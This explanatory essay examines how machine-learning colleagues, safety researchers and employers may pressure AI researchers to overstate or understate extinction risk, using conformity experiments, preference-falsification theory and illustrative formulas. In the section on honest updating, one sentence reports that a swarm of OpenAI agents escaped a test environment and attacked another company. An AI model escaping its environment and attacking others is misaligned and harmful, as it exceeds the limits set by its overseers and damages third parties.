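# Which audience exerts pressure on what AI researchers say about risk

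## Stated views, held views and the three audiences

Some AI researchers say publicly that AI could kill everyone, while others call the idea far-fetched. What researchers say may not match what they think, because their listeners can reward one answer and penalise another. The three audiences that matter most are machine-learning colleagues, many of whom doubt the danger; safety researchers, who stress it; and the company that employs them.

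Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, a number he himself considers absurdly high. He gave it on camera in a series of interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The non-profit Palisade Research put the interviews online in autumn 2026, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes them. If Nanda repeated the figure at a machine-learning conference, many listeners might find it extravagant. At a safety workshop, it would be low compared with the estimate of someone like Geoffrey Irving, another interviewee, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and likens the odds to a coin toss. If he gave it to a reporter with a press officer listening, it could become a headline with Google's name in it. The three audiences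 would give Nanda reasons to adjust his figure in different directions, but this does not imply that he does.

### The basic terms

A researcher's held view is what they believe about AI risk, whether or not they share it. Their stated view is what they tell a given audience under their own name. The gap is the stated view minus the held view. A researcher who believes the chance of extinction is 10% but tells a conference it is 3% has a gap of minus seven percentage points, an understatement. If the same researcher tells a workshop it is 20%, the gap is plus ten points, an overstatement. A researcher with one held view can therefore have different stated views for different audiences.

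The words "under his or her own name" distinguish a stated view from an anonymous answer. Nobody can observe a held view directly, and an anonymous answer is usually the nearest substitute. Even anonymous answers can show a sponsor effect, which is a change in survey answers that comes from knowing who is asking. A researcher who declines to give a number has no stated view on that question, so there is no gap between stated and held views to measure, even if he or she declined out of fear of the audience.

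An audience norm is the view that a speaker thinks an audience wants or expects to hear. Conformity pressure is the social or material penalty that the speaker expects for departing from that norm. The speaker can be wrong about the norm. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should concern themselves with catastrophic risks. This might surprise a speaker who expects AI experts to be hostile to that view. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

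The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for misreporting one's own view under social pressure. Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, which defines a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures" and falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from it. Not every gap between stated and held views is falsification, because a careless phrase or an editor's cut can also leave a researcher on record with a view he or she does not hold, without any social pressure. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, alleged falsification in Kuran's full sense when he wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press and voice fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post.

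### What each audience can give or withhold

Machine-learning academics control peer review, hiring and reputation. Acceptance at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML counts heavily towards a doctorate, a post or a promotion. These conferences generally hide authors' names from reviewers, so a reviewer cannot easily penalise a researcher known to worry about AI risk, but can still dismiss the subject as not serious. Hiring committees and colleagues also know who the author is. Papers on existential risk can still be accepted. The bibliography of *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) lists one from ICML's 2025 position track, in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment. This is a single acceptance in a track for argued opinion, and it does not show how many such papers reviewers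 rejected.

Part of the norm among these colleagues concerns what counts as science. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, argued in the same article that making a pathogen is like building Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. These are arguments rather than sanctions, and they may be right, but a speaker who expects to meet them has a motive to talk about reliability and leave out extinction. Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022 and found, in Field's account, that machine-learning researchers prefer material written by other machine-learning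 researchers, in a more technical and less philosophical style. A worried researcher who adopts that style hasn't changed their view, but the audience may well think they are less worried.

Safety researchers can offer grants, jobs and standing. Their field is much smaller, so a few people's opinion of a newcomer can decide whether an application succeeds. A low estimate is the risky answer with this audience, because a speaker who says 1% may seem not to have understood the arguments, or to have no good reason to want the grant. The field probably expects people to take the danger seriously more than it expects a particular number, since people with good standing in it differ enormously on the number. Researchers can also be penalized online. Field describes a debate there that has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults, so a public estimate in either direction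 can earn a researcher a label.

An employer controls a researcher's salary, often their equity, and their legal exposure under confidentiality terms. Equity ties an employee's wealth to how investors and customers see the company, so a damaging quotation could hurt even a researcher whom no manager has pressured. SMARTmania reports that when the Palisade interviewers raised the suspicion that talk of danger is marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Her caution applies in both directions, since a paid researcher might play the danger down to protect the firm or play it up because a product that could end the world sounds powerful.

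An employer's norm, then, need not be reassuring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects warnings from the heads of three leading companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk of xAI spoke of a fundamental risk to civilisation. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to align AI systems with human values, wrote on X while employed there that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade is above 10%. His number falls within the range his chief executive had given for a broader set of outcomes, so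 it is hard to read as defiance.

Such companies probably have two norms, one about AI in general and one about the company's own conduct. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, and Altman agreed. Irving, who has left two employers, replied that this was too little and that the companies could stop on their own. An employee can perhaps repeat Amodei's view without penalty but not Irving's, even though both express alarm.

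The three audiences also overlap. Hubinger and Nanda are safety researchers who work for companies, and machine-learning academics can read whatever they post. Unlike a talk at a closed workshop, which reaches one audience, a post on X reaches all three at once, so the researcher has to decide whose disapproval to risk.

### What counts as a view on risk

"How worried are you?" combines several questions: how likely AI is to cause extinction or something comparable, how that danger ranks among other worries about AI, such as disinformation or unemployment, and whether development should slow down. People can agree on one and disagree on another. In the survey that the research project AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the median researcher gave a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports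 that 34% wanted faster global progress and another 34% wanted slower. More of them had serious concerns about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). These answers don't contradict each other, because somebody can put extinction at 10%, worry more about deepfakes, and want faster progress because of the diseases it might cure.

Surveys of AI risk define "catastrophe" differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set the threshold at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have a better than 10% chance of reaching it by 2030 under business as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* set a lower bar, an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and its median expert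 put the probability at 62%. A researcher who tells one interviewer that a catastrophe is likely and another that extinction is unlikely may be accurately reporting the same held view both times. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors also found that small changes in wording moved the share of researchers giving at least 10% to outcomes as bad as extinction between 38% and 51%. Two statements can show a gap between a researcher's stated and held views only if they answer the same question.

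Experts' published estimates of the probability of doom range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy), both cited by Field. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Paul Christiano at 46%. It warns that many of these figures come without a time frame and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something vaguer.

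### Two kinds of influence

Other people's opinions can change what a researcher says in two ways, which the social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished in 1955 in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another". People agree in order to gain acceptance or avoid a penalty. Informational influence is an influence to accept what others say "as evidence about reality". It usually leads to private acceptance, a real change of opinion, according to OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming*. The researcher's held and stated views then change together. Under normative influence, a researcher may change what they say without changing what they believe.

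Deutsch and Gerard separated the influence of other people's information from the influence of belonging to a group. Their students judged which of three lines matched a fourth, an easy task, after seeing what they believed were the unanimous and plainly wrong answers of three other students. Students who sat in separate booths and answered by button made an average of 5.92 errors in the direction of the false majority over two series of judgments. Other students in the same booths were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, and they averaged 12.47. The supposed answers carried the same information in both conditions, so the extra errors can reasonably be attributed to a sense of belonging to a group. Nearly half of the students in the ticket condition mentioned, without prompting, an obligation to the other members, although following a wrong majority could only hurt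 the group's score. Students who sat face to face with the others, with no prize on offer, averaged 7.08 errors. Anonymity therefore weakened the pressure but did not remove it, partly because some students in the booths never understood that the others could not identify them.

Unlike line-matching, AI risk has no right answer in plain sight. Deutsch and Gerard hypothesised that the less certain people are of their own judgment, the more both informational and normative influence will sway them. If so, extinction estimates should be unusually easy to sway. IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that nobody knows how to estimate it. A machine-learning researcher who thinks the chance is 5% might spend a weekend at a safety workshop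 where most people say 40%, and leave saying 20%. She could say this because she had decided that people who have worked on the question for years know something she does not, or equally because she had grown tired of looking naive.

### Selection and honest changes of mind

Two groups can also differ because of selection, meaning who joins, answers or stays, even when everyone states their views sincerely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a median estimate in the 40–60% band among people at a public Harvard University event on AI existential risk, before the speakers began. The median was 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people who attend an event about extinction tend to be worried already, and partly to changes in the question, the answer format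 and the date. The Palisade interviews have the same weakness. The organisation approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The twelve alarmed insiders could therefore all be sincere and still be unrepresentative of their colleagues' views.

Selection also happens through career choice. People who think the danger is grave have more reason to go into safety research than people who think it is remote, so safety researchers and other AI researchers would give different answers even if everyone spoke candidly. Showing conformity requires evidence that the same people, or randomly assigned groups, answer differently in front of different audiences.

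Honest updating is harder to distinguish from audience pressure, because the same person does change what he or she says. In September 2026 Christiano said that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, which was evidence to update on. But Coxon's post had also drawn millions of readers in the preceding days, and may have made such statements easier to make. If that was all that changed, what people said before September differed from what they believed, and the newer statements closed the gap. A change over time is therefore weak evidence unless one also knows what the person was telling other audiences at the same time, since an honest updater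 should give all of them the new answer.

These cases aside, two questions remain. The first is whether machine-learning colleagues and employers mostly lead researchers to understate the risk and safety colleagues lead them to overstate it, and by how much. The second is whether any such distortion gives reason to think that the people under pressure are right about the danger.

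## How an audience sets the direction of a gap

Whether a researcher shades an estimate up or down depends on where their own view lies relative to the audience's norm. Sceptical colleagues and safety colleagues can therefore each push some estimates up and others down. A short formula, built for this reference, illustrates how. Its numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has fitted it to AI researchers.

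### A formula for the gap

Let p be a researcher's held view of the chance of extinction, m the audience norm and s the stated view. A weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly conformity pressure acts on the researcher. The stated view is then an average of p and m:

s = (1 − w)p + wm

Subtracting p from both sides gives the gap:

s − p = w(m − p)

Researchers say exactly what they believe when the weight w is 0, and repeat the norm when it is 1. The weight affects only the size of the gap. The direction of the gap depends on whether the norm is above or below what they believe.

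A researcher with p = 10% and w = 0.5 says 6% at a sceptical seminar where the norm is 2%, a gap of minus four points. At a safety workshop where the norm is 26%, she says 18%, a gap of plus eight points. She says 7% if her employer prefers reassurance and the norm is 4%, and 15% if her employer warns of danger and the norm is 20%.

A colleague with the same weight who believes the risk is 40% would say 33% at the safety workshop and 21% at the seminar, so he would understate the risk even at the workshop. The two researchers' beliefs are 30 points apart, but their statements are only 15 points apart in either room. An audience can thus make researchers seem to agree more than they do, whichever way it leans.

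Golman models people who want both esteem and authenticity, which could explain why they would average their opinion with the room's. Opinions reveal values, so expressing a popular opinion brings esteem, while expressing an insincere one makes the speaker less authentic. One way to derive the formula from this trade-off is to suppose that the speaker's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from p and from m. The speaker then minimises a(s − p)² + b(s − m)², where a is the importance of authenticity and b the importance of esteem. The minimum is at s = (ap + bm)/(a + b), so w = b/(a + b). If the two matter equally, w is 0.5, and if esteem matters twice as much, w is two thirds.

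Some audiences probably influence researchers more than others. *Bringing Reference Groups Back* (2014) reviews studies of when people voice an opinion, several of which found that people respond more to the groups around them than to national opinion. In one, by Oshagan in 1996, the reference group had more influence even when the majority opinions in the group and the nation were equally salient. If the same holds for AI researchers, the views of a laboratory group or a few close collaborators may matter more than those of the field as a whole.

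Ye, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions*, use an equation of the same form, in which the norm is the average of what a person's neighbours say, but they also let held views change. Suppose the researcher who starts at 10% works among people who all say 2%, and gives equal weight to their opinion and her starting view. Her held view settles at 6%, and with w still at 0.5 she says 4%. Her statement has moved six points, but the gap is only minus two because she has changed her mind by the other four. A small gap can therefore accompany a large influence. Their model reproduced the range of responses in a classic conformity experiment, but it was fitted to old laboratory data and not tested on experts.

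### Two audiences at once

When sceptics and safety researchers are both listening, the formula has two norms and two weights:

s = (1 − w₁ − w₂)p + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂

Suppose the researcher with p = 10% puts a weight of 0.4 on the sceptics' norm of 2%, 0.2 on the safety researchers' norm of 26%, and the remaining 0.4 on her own belief. She says 0.8 + 5.2 + 4 = 10%, which is what she believes. The sceptics pull her answer down by 3.2 points and the safety researchers pull it up by the same amount, so a zero gap does not show that she is free from pressure. If she moved to a job where the sceptics' opinion no longer mattered to her, she would say 13.2% without having changed her mind.

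In that example she states her held view by luck. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, describe a case they call mutual discipline, in which opposite temptations make honesty the best choice. Their speaker makes claims that cannot be checked, and she gains or loses only from what each listener believes. A hypothetical researcher knows whether the risk is high or low. When it is high, she gains 3 units by convincing safety funders of the truth and loses 1 by convincing sceptical colleagues of it. When it is low, she loses 1 by convincing the funders of the truth and gains 3 by convincing the sceptics. Alone with the funders she would always say "high", and alone with the sceptics she would always say "low", so neither would have reason to believe her. In front of both, the truth gains her 2 units whether the risk is high or low, so they can believe her.

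A second audience can also make a speaker less honest with the first. If the second audience would penalize the truth heavily enough, the speaker will not say in public what they would have told the first audience in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. Whether public statements are less candid than private ones depends on what the speaker stands to gain or lose with each audience.

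### Keeping quiet

Researchers can also say nothing. Suppose five of them put the risk at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, a median of 10%. At a sceptical venue, the two most worried keep quiet and the other three speak candidly, so the audience hears 1%, 5% and 10%, a median of 5%. At a safety venue, the two least worried keep quiet, and the audience hears 10%, 20% and 40%, a median of 20%. Nobody who spoke had a gap between stated and held views, yet the two audiences would get very different impressions of what researchers think.

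Silence on one side can distort opinion polls in the same way. Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, studied a 1992 American survey that asked whether the federal government should ensure that black and white children attend the same schools. It recorded 49.4% in favour, but 35.3% of respondents gave no opinion. Berinsky modelled both whether people answered and what they answered, and found that the unmeasured factors that led people to answer also led them to favour integration. He concluded that some opponents said "don't know" to hide their views, and that the poll overstated support. He inferred this from a statistical model, since the silent respondents never gave their views, but the same method predicted New York's 1989 mayoral election better than the raw polls had.

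Silence can also lead to more silence. The German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this the spiral of silence. People who believe they are in the minority stop speaking, which makes the minority look smaller and silences more of its members. For example, if ten colleagues all hold 10% but wrongly believe that the others expect 2%, then with w = 0.5 they all say 6%. If each then takes 6% as the norm, they say 8% next time, then 9%, and the mistake fades. But if they all keep quiet, the mistake can persist because nobody hears anything that could correct it.

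Gaisbauer, Olbrich and Banisch (2019), in *The dynamics of opinion expression*, modelled the spiral of silence as a game with two groups whose opinions never change. People speak if the like-minded voices around them outweigh the opposing ones by more than a threshold that represents the downside of speaking. We can apply these conditions to a department of 100 researchers who all hear one another equally, 20 of them worried about AI and 80 not. If the threshold is a tenth of the weight of everyone a person could hear, three outcomes are stable: nobody speaks, only the 80 speak, or only the 20 speak. In the last case, the 80 each hear 20 worried colleagues and no one who agrees with them, so none of them wants to go first. Which outcome occurs depends on who was speaking at the start.

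In that department, all 100 people could not keep speaking, because the 20 would hear too many opponents and fall silent. They could all keep speaking if members of each group paid ten times as much attention to their own group as to the other. A separate safety community, with its own workshops and forums, may therefore help a worried minority speak in public. Gaisbauer and colleagues sort everyone into two uniform blocks, unlike real professions. *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025) treats this as a limitation and puts the game on more realistic networks.

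### Why many people can start speaking at once

Kuran's theory of preference falsification explains how a widely shared opinion can stay hidden and then surface within days. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, imagines people choosing in public between a government and its opposition. Each person adds up two kinds of benefit:

V = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here y is the side the person takes in public and x is the private preference. R is the reputational benefit, which grows with the number of people on the same side. N is the benefit of integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x. Kuran leaves out any benefit from changing the government, because one person's declaration hardly affects the outcome. He also assumes that taking a side always brings more benefit than taking a position in between. People in his model therefore switch sides abruptly, whereas in the averaging formula they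 adjust their stated views gradually.

People differ in how much of a group they must see act before they join in. Granovetter (1978) called this proportion a person's threshold and illustrated it with riots. Suppose ten researchers all privately want AI development to slow down, and their thresholds for saying so are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The researcher with a threshold of 0% speaks first, so 10% of the group has now spoken. That is enough for the second researcher to speak, then the third, until all ten have spoken. If the second researcher's threshold were 20% instead of 10%, only the first would speak. An observer would see a unanimous group in the first case and a lone eccentric in the second, although all ten researchers want the same thing in both.

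In one of Kuran's examples, nobody publicly supports the opposition, and this is stable. Its support falls back to nothing if people come to expect that less than 20% of the population will support it, and climbs to 100% if they expect more. Growing private discontent can bring a society closer to such a tipping point but cannot start the shift in support alone, since in this model people act only when their expectations or incentives change. That is why such shifts surprise even well-informed observers. Kuran notes that the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell. He later applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that people who hid their dislike of communist governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

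In Kuran's theory, people may still hide their views after a bandwagon starts. As the opposition grows, people who privately prefer the government begin to find it risky to say so, and they publicly switch sides too. Their preference falsification then favors the opposition instead of the government. The burst of warnings that followed Coxon's resignation could therefore include researchers who had been afraid to sound worried, others who were now afraid to sound complacent, and some who had changed their minds.

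### Distorting advice to look unbiased

Conformity draws a speaker towards what the audience believes, but a speaker may also move away from what a biased person would say. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she tells a policy maker so, he will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other matters. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgment. Since the policy maker can foresee this, he learns little from her recommendation even when it is sincere. In Morris's model, she wants a good reputation only so that her later advice will count.

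The same mechanism could apply to advice about AI. Suppose an adviser has evidence on whether the danger is high or low, and the evidence is right three times in four. The listener starts at 50% on the danger and at 50% on whether the adviser is honest. A biased adviser always says "high". If honest advisers report their evidence, Morris's formulas give the following results:

| What the adviser says | What turns out to be true | Listener's belief that the adviser is honest |
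|---|---|---|
| "High" | Danger was high | Falls from 50% to 43% |
| "High" | Danger was low | Falls from 50% to 20% |
| "Low" | Either | Rises from 50% to 100% |

The adviser loses standing by giving a warning even when events prove her right, because a biased adviser would have given it too. Her warning raises the listener's estimate of the danger only to 58%, whereas her evidence would justify 75% if he knew she was honest. If she cares enough about her future influence, she will say "low" whatever her evidence shows. Morris proves that when reputation matters enough, the listener learns nothing from the advice. In milder cases, the suspicion can make biased advisers moderate their claims and help listeners identify them.

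The direction of the distortion depends on which bias the audience suspects. An employee of an AI company might overstate the risk to people who think companies conceal it, and understate it to people who think talk of extinction is marketing. The employer would not have to ask for either. If the audience suspects both biases and the speaker can choose among more than two answers, Morris expects statements to cluster in the middle. Some answers of around 10% could result from this clustering, though many researchers may actually believe 10%.

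Morris's result applies to judgments that nobody can check. If the adviser could prove what evidence she had seen, concern for her reputation could keep her honest. The result therefore fits a personal estimate of extinction risk better than the results of a published safety test. Reputation can also push the other way. Morris cites work in which managers who want to look clever say what everyone expects, while Chen and Ishida, replying to Morris, show that career concerns can lead experts to distort their advice in a contrarian direction, which Chen and Ishida call political incorrectness.

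### What each explanation predicts

Comparing what a person says to two audiences can show that the audience affects their answers, but not which answer is nearer to what they believe. In the first example, the researcher who holds 10% says 6% at the seminar and 18% at the workshop, while her colleague, who holds 40%, says 21% and 33%. Both give estimates 12 points higher at the workshop. This difference is w times the difference between the norms, so it doesn't depend on the view each person holds. Yet her seminar answer is nearer to what she believes, and his workshop answer is nearer to what he believes. Finding the held view requires another source, such as an anonymous answer, which still wouldn't show whether that view is correct.

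The table shows the pattern to expect if only one explanation applied, assuming the norm is low among machine-learning colleagues and high among safety colleagues. In practice, several explanations may apply at once, and people who leave an employer may also have changed their minds.

| Explanation | What the same researcher says | Who keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from sceptical colleagues | A lower risk to machine-learning colleagues than anonymously, if the held view is above their norm | The most worried, at machine-learning venues |
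| Pressure from safety colleagues | A higher risk to safety colleagues than anonymously if the held view is below their norm, and a lower risk if it is above | The least worried, at safety venues |
| Pressure from employers | Something closer to the company's line, reassuring or alarming, while employed than anonymously or after leaving | Critics of the company's own conduct, until they leave |
| Selection alone | The same thing to every audience, named or anonymous, although groups differ from one another | People with less interest in the question, whoever is listening |

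## Experiments in which the audience was varied

AI researchers who speak at machine-learning conferences may sound calmer than those who speak at safety workshops because the audience affects what they say, or because calmer people go to the conferences. An experimenter can rule out the second explanation by assigning people to audiences at random. The groups then start with about the same views, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow, so any larger difference in their answers must come from the audience. If one group answers anonymously, comparing its average answer with those of the other groups also shows in which direction each audience moved people's answers.

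An average can stay the same when individual answers move in opposite directions. Suppose half of a group believes the risk is 2% and half believes it is 30%, and the audience expects to hear 16%. If everyone moves halfway towards that figure, they say 9% and 23%. The average is still 16%, but the spread has narrowed from 28 percentage points to 14.

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind since the 1950s, mostly on students and on subjects far from AI.

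### Listeners with known and unknown views

In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people for their opinions on political issues. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their answers to a liberal, to a conservative, or to someone whose views they did not know. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a chapter Tetlock wrote two years later, people who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated positions towards the listener's and thought no more deeply than usual. People who did not know the listener's views hardly shifted, but they reasoned in more complex ways and seemed to be preparing for objections from either side. Their slight shift was in the liberal direction, perhaps because they guessed that a fellow student would be liberal.

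Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, repeated the experiment with 325 people and also varied when they wrote down their thoughts. Half had five minutes to do so before giving their opinions, and the other half gave their opinions first. Everyone knew from the start whether they would have to justify themselves, and to whom. The issues were affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. In the table, opinions run from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal. Coders also rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7, giving a 1 to thoughts that showed a single side of the issue and a 5 to thoughts that related several sides to one another.

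| Expected listener | Opinion, thoughts written first | Opinion, given at once | Complexity of thoughts written before the opinion | Complexity of thoughts written after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who had five minutes to think moved 0.69 points towards a liberal listener and 0.43 points towards a conservative one. Those who answered at once showed no reliable shift. This surprised the experimenters, who had thought such shifts were automatic. They concluded that people had used the five minutes to imagine how the listener saw the issue and had adopted some of that view.

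The written thoughts support this reading. The experimenters had promised to keep them confidential, yet people who expected a liberal listener wrote more liberal thoughts per issue than the anonymous group (2.00 against 1.75) and fewer conservative ones (0.49 against 0.78). When Tetlock and colleagues adjusted for these thoughts, the shift in opinions shrank but did not disappear. Part of the shift was therefore probably a change in what people believed at that moment, and the rest was a gap between what they said and what they believed. A researcher who spends a week preparing a talk for a safety workshop has far more time to imagine the audience than one who answers a reporter's question in a corridor, so the audience may influence the prepared talk more.

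People also shifted more toward the liberal listener, moving 31% of the way to the liberal and 11% of the way to the conservative if we assume that they pictured both listeners at the ends of the scale. The experimenters attributed this difference to the liberal atmosphere around the study, which probably made people less willing to move right. If so, the prevailing views in a profession may limit how far its members will shift toward a dissenting listener. Socially anxious people shifted no more than others. People who expected to justify their views felt more nervous than the anonymous group but also said they were having more fun, so they did not simply dislike having to justify themselves.

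Other experiments suggest that people do not always move towards the listener's opinion. Cialdini, Levy, Herman and Evenbeck (*Attitudinal Politics*, 1973) and R. Glen Hass (1975) told some people to expect a listener who shared their opinion but held it more strongly. These people moved slightly towards the middle of the scale, away from the listener. A middle position is easier to defend, and it makes the speaker look open-minded. A researcher who believes the risk is 10% might therefore still say 10%, or even 8%, to an audience that mostly says 40%, whereas the averaging formula in the previous section would predict a rise.

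*Coping with accountability cross-pressures* (Green, Visser and Tetlock, 2000) compared people who answered anonymously, people who were accountable to one audience, and people who were accountable to two audiences with opposed views. Of those facing opposed audiences, some worked out complex compromises, while others avoided the decision by passing it to someone else, putting it off or leaving. A researcher whose post on X will reach both sceptics and safety colleagues has the same options. If the researcher writes that "nobody can put a number on this", it may be a considered judgment or a way to avoid the question.

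Most of these participants had little at stake. Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) put account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Having to answer for their decisions could lead them to stress the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to stress whatever the people they answered to would find acceptable. Their situation was closer to an AI company employee's than that of a student chatting with a stranger, but the meeting was simulated and nobody's job depended on it.

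### Committing to an answer first

Some people in the 1989 experiment gave their opinions before writing down their thoughts. Among them, those who expected to justify themselves wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts than the anonymous group, whoever the listener was, because they were collecting reasons why they were right. Giving an opinion first did not have this effect on people who stayed anonymous. A researcher who has published an estimate of 5% and must defend it on panels may also collect reasons for it, and keep saying 5% after the evidence has changed. This would produce a gap without pressure from the present audience's norm, because the researcher would be conforming to his or her own earlier statement.

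Committing to an answer before hearing the group's can also protect people from its influence. In Deutsch and Gerard's line-judging experiment, 101 students each made two series of 18 judgments, and the supposed other participants were unanimously wrong on 12 of each 18. Among students who sat face to face with the majority, those who first wrote their answers on a sheet that they signed and handed in made an average of 2.52 errors in the majority's direction, compared with 7.08 for those who wrote nothing. In anonymous booths, the averages were 1.38 and 5.92. Other students in the booths first wrote their answers on a pad that they wiped clean after each judgment, so that nobody else could see what they had written, and they averaged 3.90 errors, still fewer than those who wrote nothing.

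Anonymity alone removed only about a sixth of the errors that students made face to face. In Solomon Asch's original version of the experiment, students who judged the lines alone made well under one error on average. The comparison is rough, since Asch's experiment was different and had fewer judgments, but it suggests that most of the group's influence remained in the booths. Deutsch and Gerard attribute part of what remained to informational influence, since three people who all see the same thing are usually right. An anonymous survey may likewise free AI researchers from the fear of disapproval, but a researcher whose colleagues all say 2% may still answer 2% out of trust in their judgment.

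The order of the two series also mattered. In one series the lines stayed in view, and in the other the experimenter removed them before anyone answered. Students who began with the harder series, answering from memory, averaged 5.71 errors over both, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. After going along with the majority when they were unsure, they seem to have gone along with it more readily when they could see it was wrong.

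### When speakers come to believe what they said

Some shifts in stated opinion disappear as soon as the audience is gone. In a Government Executive interview (2017), Tetlock compares them to an elastic band that snaps back. Cialdini and colleagues found in 1976 that people who shifted their opinions before a discussion tended to return to their original views when the experimenter cancelled it. If all shifts were like this, an anonymous question asked a few days after a talk would reveal what the speaker actually believes.

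Higgins and Rholes (1978), in *"Saying is believing"*, found that people who adjusted a description to suit a listener later shifted their own memories and opinions to match. Participants read an essay about a man called Donald, whose behaviour could seem either good or bad, such as persistent or stubborn. They then described Donald, without naming him, to a listener who supposedly knew him and had to work out who he was. Participants who had heard that the listener liked Donald described him more kindly than those who had heard that the listener disliked him. Later, their memories of the essay and their own opinions of Donald leaned the same way as their descriptions.

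Speakers' memories shifted towards the audience's attitude only if they had produced a message. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) recount that the effect disappeared in the original experiment when participants expected to describe Donald but never did so, even though they knew what the audience thought. Higgins, Echterhoff and colleagues add that speakers must also feel that they and the audience share a view of the matter. In an experiment that Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins describe in *Adjusting shared reality*, people spoke to a member of a group they did not belong to, and then learned from the experimenter, rather than from the listener, that their message had succeeded. Their memories did not shift towards the listener's attitude.

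The audience a researcher identifies with may therefore have the more lasting influence. A safety researcher who plays down extinction to a room of sceptics, whom she regards as outsiders, will probably keep her original belief. If she then exaggerates the danger to safety colleagues whose company she values, she may come to believe the exaggeration. An anonymous survey a month later would then show that her views differed from what she told the sceptics but matched what she told her colleagues, even if both audiences had influenced her statements equally at the time. The pattern would be reversed for a machine-learning researcher who identifies with the sceptics. However, these experiments tested memories and impressions of a stranger, and a researcher who has thought about AI risk for years may be much harder to influence.

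### What listeners lose when people answer in public

If every student overstated support for a policy by the same amount, it would do listeners little harm, because anyone who knew the amount could subtract it. Listeners lose information when people who disagree start to give the same answer. Suppose a class of 100 divides evenly over a sensitive statement, and half of the 50 who reject it say in public that they accept it. A listener hears 75 acceptances, of which only 50, or two-thirds, are sincere. A listener who takes them all at face value will overestimate the number of supporters by 25.

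*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) compares college students' answers to sensitive social and political questions in private and in public. Concern for their image led students to report different attitudes in public, and their public answers revealed less about what they thought. Listeners only partly corrected for this, which made the loss of information worse. High or low estimates of AI risk may not carry the same stigma as views on those questions, so the effect may differ in size among AI researchers. The partial correction is likely to be more general, since a listener can't easily tell how much of a researcher's low estimate is due to tact.

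### Whether anonymous answers are accurate

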